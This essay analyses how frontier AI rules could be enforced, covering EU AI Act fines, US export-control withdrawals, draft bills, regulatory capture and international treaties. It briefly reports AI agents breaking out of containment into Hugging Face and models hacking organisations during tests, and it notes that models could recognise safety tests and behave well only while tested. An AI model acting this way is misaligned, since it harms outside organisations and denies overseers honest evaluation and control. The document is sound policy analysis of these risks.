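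*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. This is sensible, because a company that had broken a safety rule would hide the evidence if the fine for hiding it were smaller.

Companies also have rights against the Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that they can rely on the procedural protections in EU product law, which include a statement of reasons and, except in urgent cases, at least ten working days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Appeals protect companies from mistakes, but they can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the final judgment went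 against the Commission in 2024.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose breaking a rule would gain a company G, the company would have to pay a penalty F if punished, and the chance of that is d. A company that cares only about money obeys the rule if

dF > G

The earlier calculation for broken promises also applies here, with a fine in place of the public's reaction. If a company would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it.

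A company may escape punishment even if inspectors detect its breach. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 60% chance of proving it and an 80% chance of winning the appeal, the company has only a 24% chance of paying (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). The penalty then has to exceed $417 million.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below either figure. The attorney general could count several violations, but would need more than 200 to deter this breach even at the 50% chance. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's 3% comes to $600 million, which would deter the breach if the company saw more than a one-in-six chance of paying it.

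But even $600 million would not deter a company that expected to gain $5 billion by breaking the rule. An agency can remove that gain by making the company withdraw the model. The European powers here are weaker than they first appear, because the Commission can "request" a withdrawal, but the AI Act punishes refusal with a fine, up to the same 3%. If the company made a quarter of its $20 billion in annual sales in Europe, it would be risking $600 million to protect $5 billion a year. The Commission might fine it again, and a company with offices and customers in Europe would probably not want an open fight with its regulator. But an agency that could block sales directly would not have to rely on the company's reluctance to fight.

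### Why not wait for the accident and sue?

Instead of employing inspectors, a state could let accident victims sue the company responsible. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the best precautions itself. Rules set in advance work better when the company could not pay for the harm, or when victims might never sue, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to its source. Shavell also noted that courts incur costs only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator costs money every year.

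Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay. If a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage with its next model, the expected harm is $50 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it would not spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Doubling the damages a court could award would not change this, because the accident would bankrupt the developer either way. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning court to hear a lawsuit.

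A rule set in advance can penalise a developer for omitting a safeguard instead of for causing a disaster. If omitting the safeguard saves the developer $3 billion and the chance of punishment is 50%, the fine has to exceed $6 billion to deter it. This developer could pay that much, but it is ten times the EU's maximum of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. For very expensive safeguards, the power to keep a model off the market therefore matters more than the power to fine.

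Frontier AI is a hard case for Shavell's comparison of rules and lawsuits. Developers know far more than regulators, which favors lawsuits, but they could also do far more harm than they could pay for, which favors rules. Shavell thought a combination was often best, and that seems right here. Administrative costs matter little because there are so few frontier developers. Lawsuits work for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay, but dangers that could bankrupt a developer need rules.

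### Europe's first investigations

The AI Office calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

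Two incidents from July soon tested the Office. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, Euronext reports. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the companies. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) says they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

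The AI Office has the legal power to fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a formal request, or an incomplete one, like those California says it received from OpenAI. It does not have to prove that the company's tests were unsafe.

It is less clear whether the Office can punish what happened in July. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that lawyers told The Next Web, Constantin's outlet, that this puts testing out of reach, and that the New York Times called the Hugging Face case a murky area for enforcement.

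The Commission has some good replies. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, one of the two models that broke out was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol in Europe, the Commission could argue that the exemption had ended for that model. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

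A weaker argument is that the agents did end up in the real world, and the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes. But that exclusion is meant for planned trials with human participants, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents contained.

If the lawyers are right, the gap is large. The testing and halting clauses in the invented plan both apply before release, so an agency that can act only once a model is on sale could enforce neither. European legislators created the exemption for a reasonable purpose, to avoid burdening research, but it made more sense when the main worry was what customers would do with a finished model.

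The Office must also be willing to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. More than four months have passed, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers. It also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar reaction, so European officials have to consider trade and diplomacy as well as the evidence.

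### American control without a regulator

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

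The episode shows that a state can quickly take a frontier model off the market, but also what is missing when no regulator exists. Export controls were designed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, so they contain no safety standard that a developer could test its model against. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The Information reported in early November that the administration would not release information about the testing framework. Other developers could learn from Anthropic's case that the government might act, but not how to avoid the same treatment.

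A government's requests also have more force once it has shown it can give orders. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in codes now in use. On 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

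The companies' answer is roughly what the deterrence rule predicts. Restricting access to the findings protects them from blame and requires little sacrifice, but stopping the research could make them lose a lead. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also made a respectable case against a pause that week. She argued for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. An agency with a clear mandate would have to weigh that argument openly, whereas in this case the public learned of the request from a newspaper.

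### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | What distinguishes it | Effect on the invented plan |
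|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Gives the regulator tests to look at, but no fixed rule to apply |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Strong at release, less clear for models that only staff use |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Could reach testing and halting inside the company |

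The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering all four parts of enforcement, and it combines rules with lawsuits much as Shavell recommended. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028, when developers will probably have released several more generations of models. Its text is also the least settled of the proposals. It would be hard to get Trump to sign any of them, since he told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

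### Who checks when the agency lacks experts

Critics of regulation doubt that civil servants can judge systems that even their makers do not fully understand. The European office's small staff supports their doubt. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people and the whole Office 145. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 more, but Soares found that those posts still depended on the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

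An inspector's job, though, is to demand evidence, notice what is missing and arrange tests, which doesn't require the ability to build a frontier model. Governments can also hire good people when they make an effort. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has recruited more than a hundred technical staff, some from leading AI companies, although it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. Christoph's warning that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models is harder to answer, because every new agency will compete for the same people.

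An agency that is short of experts will be tempted to let companies check themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous this can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' own employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. For the MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. The FAA agreed to let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manuals. MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

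In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of the Boeing checkers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after that analysis.

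The grounding that followed cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Few fines come close to that, yet the prospect of such a loss did not prevent the accident, because the people making decisions did not think it would happen. Penalties deter managers only from taking risks they believe are real. An inspector who is free to disagree with them can address some of the risks they dismiss.

Delegated checking can work. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system for years before the 737 MAX, and in 2020 Congress kept it but gave the FAA more say over which employees do the checking. But aviation regulators also had decades of accident reports and agreed engineering standards. AI regulators have much less, so a company's own checkers would have more freedom to decide what counts as safe. Evaluators who work inside AI companies should at least be paid by someone else, and the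 company should not be able to dismiss them or read their reports before the agency does.

### What happened to other security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, looks for lessons in American rules that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, medical records, payment cards and government secrets. It concludes that such a regime needs a capable organisation to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

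| Rules for | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The power grid | Some companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's own body the power to penalise them |
| Medical records | The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose |
| Cloud services for government | Approvals took so long that some federal agencies used uncertified services |
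| Payment cards | Some of the scanning tools used to check companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Chemical sites | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023 |

The power grid is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of an agency. The industry wrote the standards, found that it could not make every utility follow them, and asked for a law. A blackout can spread from one careless utility to its neighbours, so careful utilities had a strong interest in rules that applied to all of them. Careful AI developers could have the same interest.

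Several of the other failures came from too little staff and money, which a legislature can correct but often doesn't. The payment card failure is more worrying for AI. Companies passed the security test but remained insecure because the test was poor. Even a fully staffed AI agency could make the same mistake if it relied on safety tests that a capable model can recognise and behave well in.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compare four options for AI. They expect compulsory government standards to bring the most security and the highest compliance, at the greatest cost to industry. They rank security requirements for selling to the government second, industry-run certification third and self-regulation last. These rankings are judgements. The team could not say which of the older regimes produced the best security, because too little information about companies' actual security is public.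 They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their evidence is therefore stronger on how regimes fail than on whether any particular design works.

### Slow agencies and the burden of proof

Agencies move more slowly than AI companies. The European Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Christoph notes that the team behind that law had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases. AI companies revise their safety policies so often that a two-year investigation might end with a ruling on a policy the company has already replaced.

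More funding can help an agency work faster. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and approval times fell. But an agency that depends on such fees may become reluctant to annoy the companies that pay them.

Who is harmed by a slow agency depends on whether a model can be sold while the agency decides. Under Schiff's bill, a company would have to wait for approval, so delays would cost it money. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would presumably stay on sale until the government won, leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

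Who has the burden of proof may matter more than anything else in the bills, because the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge. With such evidence, a company could not release a model if it had to prove the model safe, but it could if the government had to prove the model dangerous to stop the release.

One compromise is to let a company release its model unless the agency objects within a fixed period, say 60 days. The agency could also be allowed to suspend a model for a few weeks on strong suspicion, but would then have to justify the suspension to a judge. The American order against Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, which suggests short suspensions are practical.

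### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. It can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later and may gradually come to see problems as the companies do.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show what these experts feared but don't measure how much regulatory capture has occurred. The United States barely had an AI regulator in 2024, and the experts were describing influence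 over whether it would get one.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated illustrates this worry. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would have set a very high bar for stopping a model, let evaluators work without a licence and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Proposing a law is ordinary lobbying, and the draft would still have created powers that the federal government lacked. But Anthropic asks for regulation more loudly than any of its rivals, so legislators should not expect stronger proposals from companies that are less keen on it.

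Opponents of regulation describe capture differently, as large companies wanting strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Capture of this kind can happen, and RAND's researchers also warn that strict security standards could favour rich companies. Legislators can limit the damage by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. Exempt start-ups then gain an advantage over their bigger rivals.

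A law might be too weak to stop a dangerous model yet expensive enough to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues recommend technical expertise inside government, independent funding for researchers, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and better access for civil society. Expertise is probably the most important of these, because an agency that can run its own tests depends less on the companies.

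### Arbitrary power

An agency strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also stop a harmless one for bad reasons. Officials might punish a company for its politics or protect a favoured competitor. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two of them. The department may have had sound safety reasons, but outsiders have no good way to tell a safety decision from a reprisal as long as the government keeps its criteria secret.

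This objection is strong against secret or improvised powers but weaker against agencies in general. Governments can already interfere with AI companies through export controls, military contracts and informal requests. A statute that named the dangers, required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal would give officials less room for favouritism than they have now. The European system has most of these protections on paper, but the Commission investigates, decides and fines, so a company gets an independent judge only on appeal.

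Some people will still prefer a weak agency because they worry that a future government could abuse a strong one. This argument is more convincing the less dangerous they think unregulated AI would be. Someone who expects a few more hacking incidents at worst has good reason to worry more about abuse of the agency than about the models.

### Lost innovation

Every review delays something useful, but the cost of a short delay is easy to estimate roughly. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a 30-day review costs the company about $164 million in sales. If the model also has a small chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a review that lowers that chance by more than about one in 6,000 prevents more expected damage than it costs.

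This calculation leaves out the users, who usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Some would lose a month of better medical research or better software. Even if their loss were ten times the company's, the review would only have to lower the chance of disaster by about one in 550 to be worthwhile. The case for a short review therefore depends mostly on whether the reviewers can find anything, since a review that consisted of paperwork would cause the same losses without lowering the risk.

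Long delays and permanent restrictions are harder to defend in this way, because the losses they cause keep growing and nobody can see the products they prevented. Regulators also tend to be blamed more for accidents they allowed than for benefits they prevented, which makes them too cautious about ordinary risks. A narrow mandate helps, because an agency that may act only on catastrophic risks has no authority to delay a model for giving poor legal advice.

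The drawbacks of regulation also depend on what other countries do. If one country makes its developers wait and others do not, customers and investors may go elsewhere, and a developer there may build the dangerous model anyway. According to Uuk, the New York Times found in September that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, partly because other countries might not follow. An agency can keep a foreign model out of its own market, but it cannot send inspectors to a foreign data centre without the host country's consent.

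## Agreements between states

No government can order a foreign company to stop training AI models, so a halt in one country would gain only a little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

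States can do more by agreeing to restrain their developers together, but no police force can make them comply with a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution urging it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights in most of the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. An AI treaty needs both the United States and China, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country would see complying as in its own interest.

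### The gain from leaving

The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments, worked out what this requires in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, members of a treaty choose the effort that is best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself and still benefits from the cleaner air. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

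A simple version has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort raises every country's payoff by 1, whichever country makes it, and making q units lowers a country's own payoff by q²/2. A country acting alone makes 1 unit of effort, while each member of a treaty with k members makes k units.

| Members | Each member receives | A member that left would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
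| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Only three countries stay in the treaty, and each makes 3 units of effort instead of the 10 it would make in a full treaty. Total effort is 16, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 with full cooperation, and the countries capture about 12% of the possible gain. Barrett found more generally that a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway.

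Nobody should believe a threat by the members to abandon the treaty if one of the ten leaves, because the other nine would get 41.5 each by keeping it and only 9.5 each by abandoning it. Penalizing only the country that leaves works better. Leaving the full treaty gains a country 31.5, so all ten would stay if leaving also meant losing trade worth 32.

AI differs from pollution in two ways. First, very few countries can build frontier AI, and in the pollution model, all countries stay in the agreement when there are only two or three of them. Second, a country outside an AI halt could do much more harm than a free rider on a pollution treaty, because it could take the lead and build the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

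### If leaders understood the danger

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where many researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. If they are right, a state would gain nothing by leaving an agreement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that leaders who expected to die from the technology would "sincerely stick to a treaty, and sincerely help enforce it".

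A leader who is certain that superintelligence would be fatal has no reason to build it and good reason to stop anyone else, but this argument requires the leader to be very nearly certain. According to the same page, some state might still be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was close to that 5%, so a leader who believed the typical expert might still be tempted. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance should be enough to make governments act, which is a reasonable view of what governments ought to do but a weaker prediction of what they will do.

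The website's example of North Korea also counts against its argument, because North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law. The website says North Korea has never used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war, but building superintelligence would itself be fatal.

MIRI adds that some leaders may not be convinced, so a ban would need monitoring and, if a state persisted, perhaps military force. Convinced leaders need monitoring too, since each will suspect the others of hiding chips. They also leave office, and a 20-year halt would span five American presidential elections. If each winner had a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, it would have a 59% chance of lasting (0.9⁵). The claim about belief is therefore best taken as an explanation of why states might pay for enforcement, which would still be necessary.

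### MIRI's draft agreement

The full version of the MIRI paper (2025) contains a draft agreement with commentary. A council would run the agreement, with a technical body under it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China.

The draft begins with limits on computing power. Its drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

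| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the training compute at which California's SB 53 applies. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not train them much further. The draft would also let the technical body order a developer to pause a permitted training run if it showed worrying abilities.

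To check these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. It would update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them, although China is developing its own suppliers.

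Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so clusters below the limit are fairly harmless. The danger comes from clusters above the limit that are still small enough to hide. The drafters think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in about 12 days. Closing this serious gap would depend more on sales records, police work and informants than on satellites.

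Verification would be continuous at declared sites. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the operator had described it truthfully. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Inspectors would need surprise visits, known as challenge inspections, to check undeclared sites. MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* let a majority of a 15-member council order one, and the host country had to open the site within 24 hours. The later draft requires approval from the new council, which can act only by consensus. Read literally, that lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The veto may be unavoidable, since neither would be likely to sign a treaty that let others outvote it. But it protects the two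 countries most able to cheat, and each would have to rely on its own spies to monitor the other.

The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit today would match one trained in August 2025 with more than four times as much computing, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The technical body could lower the limits immediately, but after 30 days either superpower could veto the change. The draft therefore also bans some work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this less far-fetched than it sounds, but inspectors cannot track every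 notebook in which someone might write down a new method.

Some people who want AI development to slow down also oppose the research ban. They argue that safety research needs capable models to study and that a general ban would hold it back. Their objection holds only if stronger models can be kept under control long enough to be useful, which MIRI doubts.

The earlier version gives more detail on responses to a breach. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities, provided it published its reasons and stopped when the threat ended. The other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable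 its large chip clusters first.

These clauses deal directly with Barrett's problem. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips, much as ozone treaty members restricted trade with outsiders, and a country that left would lose the equipment that made leaving worthwhile. But a government willing to break the agreement might also refuse to hand over its chips. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The threat of force might work against a small country, but using force against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and a treaty clause saying that an air strike is not aggression would do little to reassure the country attacked.

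Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would put some secrets at risk. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence. There is a precedent for this from 1963, when the nuclear powers banned the tests they could detect from a distance but not underground tests.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

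The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has a less drastic proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a treaty under which public AI safety institutes would examine every model above a computing threshold during training. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. An international body might carry out inspections, but the states would remain responsible for enforcement.

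A sceptical government could sign this treaty more easily than MIRI's draft, because it gives up very little unless the institutes find a danger. But the burden then comes all at once, as with the invented halting clause, and the government that has to stop the work may be the one whose national champion is about to win.

The institutes' judgement is also open to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests comprehensive, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Security rules may prevent an institute from fully examining foreign models, so each country would have to trust its rival's institute to assess the rival's models. China had no single official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although several Chinese bodies did similar work.

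They think trade and a share in AI's benefits would be the best incentives to join. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Trade penalties would also take less courage to impose than air strikes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that this situation may be the default, and that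 the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves.

Sabotage has a large advantage over MIRI's approach because it does not require anyone to believe that AI could go rogue. A government confident it can control its own superintelligence will still fear a rival's. Sabotage also does not depend on states acting for the world's benefit, since the saboteur is protecting itself.

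The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, though. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project and can try again. Suppose success would be worth ten times what the project costs. If sabotage destroyed only the project, it would need more than a 90% chance of working to make the project's expected return negative. A state could strengthen deterrence by threatening wider retaliation, but that would also raise the risk of war.

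Rivals must also detect the project in time and agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. This is harder than recognising a missile launch, because a training run for a better coding assistant may look just like one for a system that designs its own successors. If the line is vague, a nervous state may strike too early or a confident one may cross it by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more transparency about what happens inside them. These precautions are sensible, but states would have to negotiate most of them, so a stable system of threats would need some of the same agreements as a treaty.

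Sabotage also stops only the AI development that a rival fears. It would not make anyone run safety tests, and a state could use it to hold back competitors while racing ahead itself.

### Regulators in a one-party state

Many treaty designs assume that each country will have an independent regulator. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators adequate independence from political decisions and the power to stop training runs and dissolve companies. Critics reply that China has no such regulators and is unlikely to create them. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party and enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities.

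Local officials are another obstacle, because growth and prestige advance their careers. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution after 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. A city with a leading AI company might protect that company in the same way, even if the national leadership intended to comply with the treaty.

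This is a strong criticism of designs that leave verification to national bodies, including the conditional treaty. It applies less to MIRI's draft, which provides for foreign inspectors. The critics suggest aiming for competence and outside checks instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led agencies work alongside international inspectors. The problem also exists in the United States, where the officials who ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models answered to the president.

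Incentives may also shift after a treaty is signed. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, and would have less to lose by leaving once it could make enough of its own.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No states are publicly negotiating an agreement like these. The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. At a summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

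In late September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China wrote "AI". The statements commit the two countries only to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless both countries have agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from their leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

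The November talks in Shenzhen produced even less on paper. Trump said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no written statement containing that agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a text, nobody can say what the agreement forbids, so it is hard to tell whether either side has broken it. It also would not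 affect the training or testing of models.

The two leaders also disagree in public about going further, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's position may be partly tactical, since it is behind in the race and has more to gain from slowing it. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue and has let the United States shape much of it.

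Chinese officials show some signs of taking the danger seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The Party would not print such a warning there by accident. But publishing an essay requires no sacrifice, and slowing one of China's own leading developers would be much better evidence that officials believe the warning.

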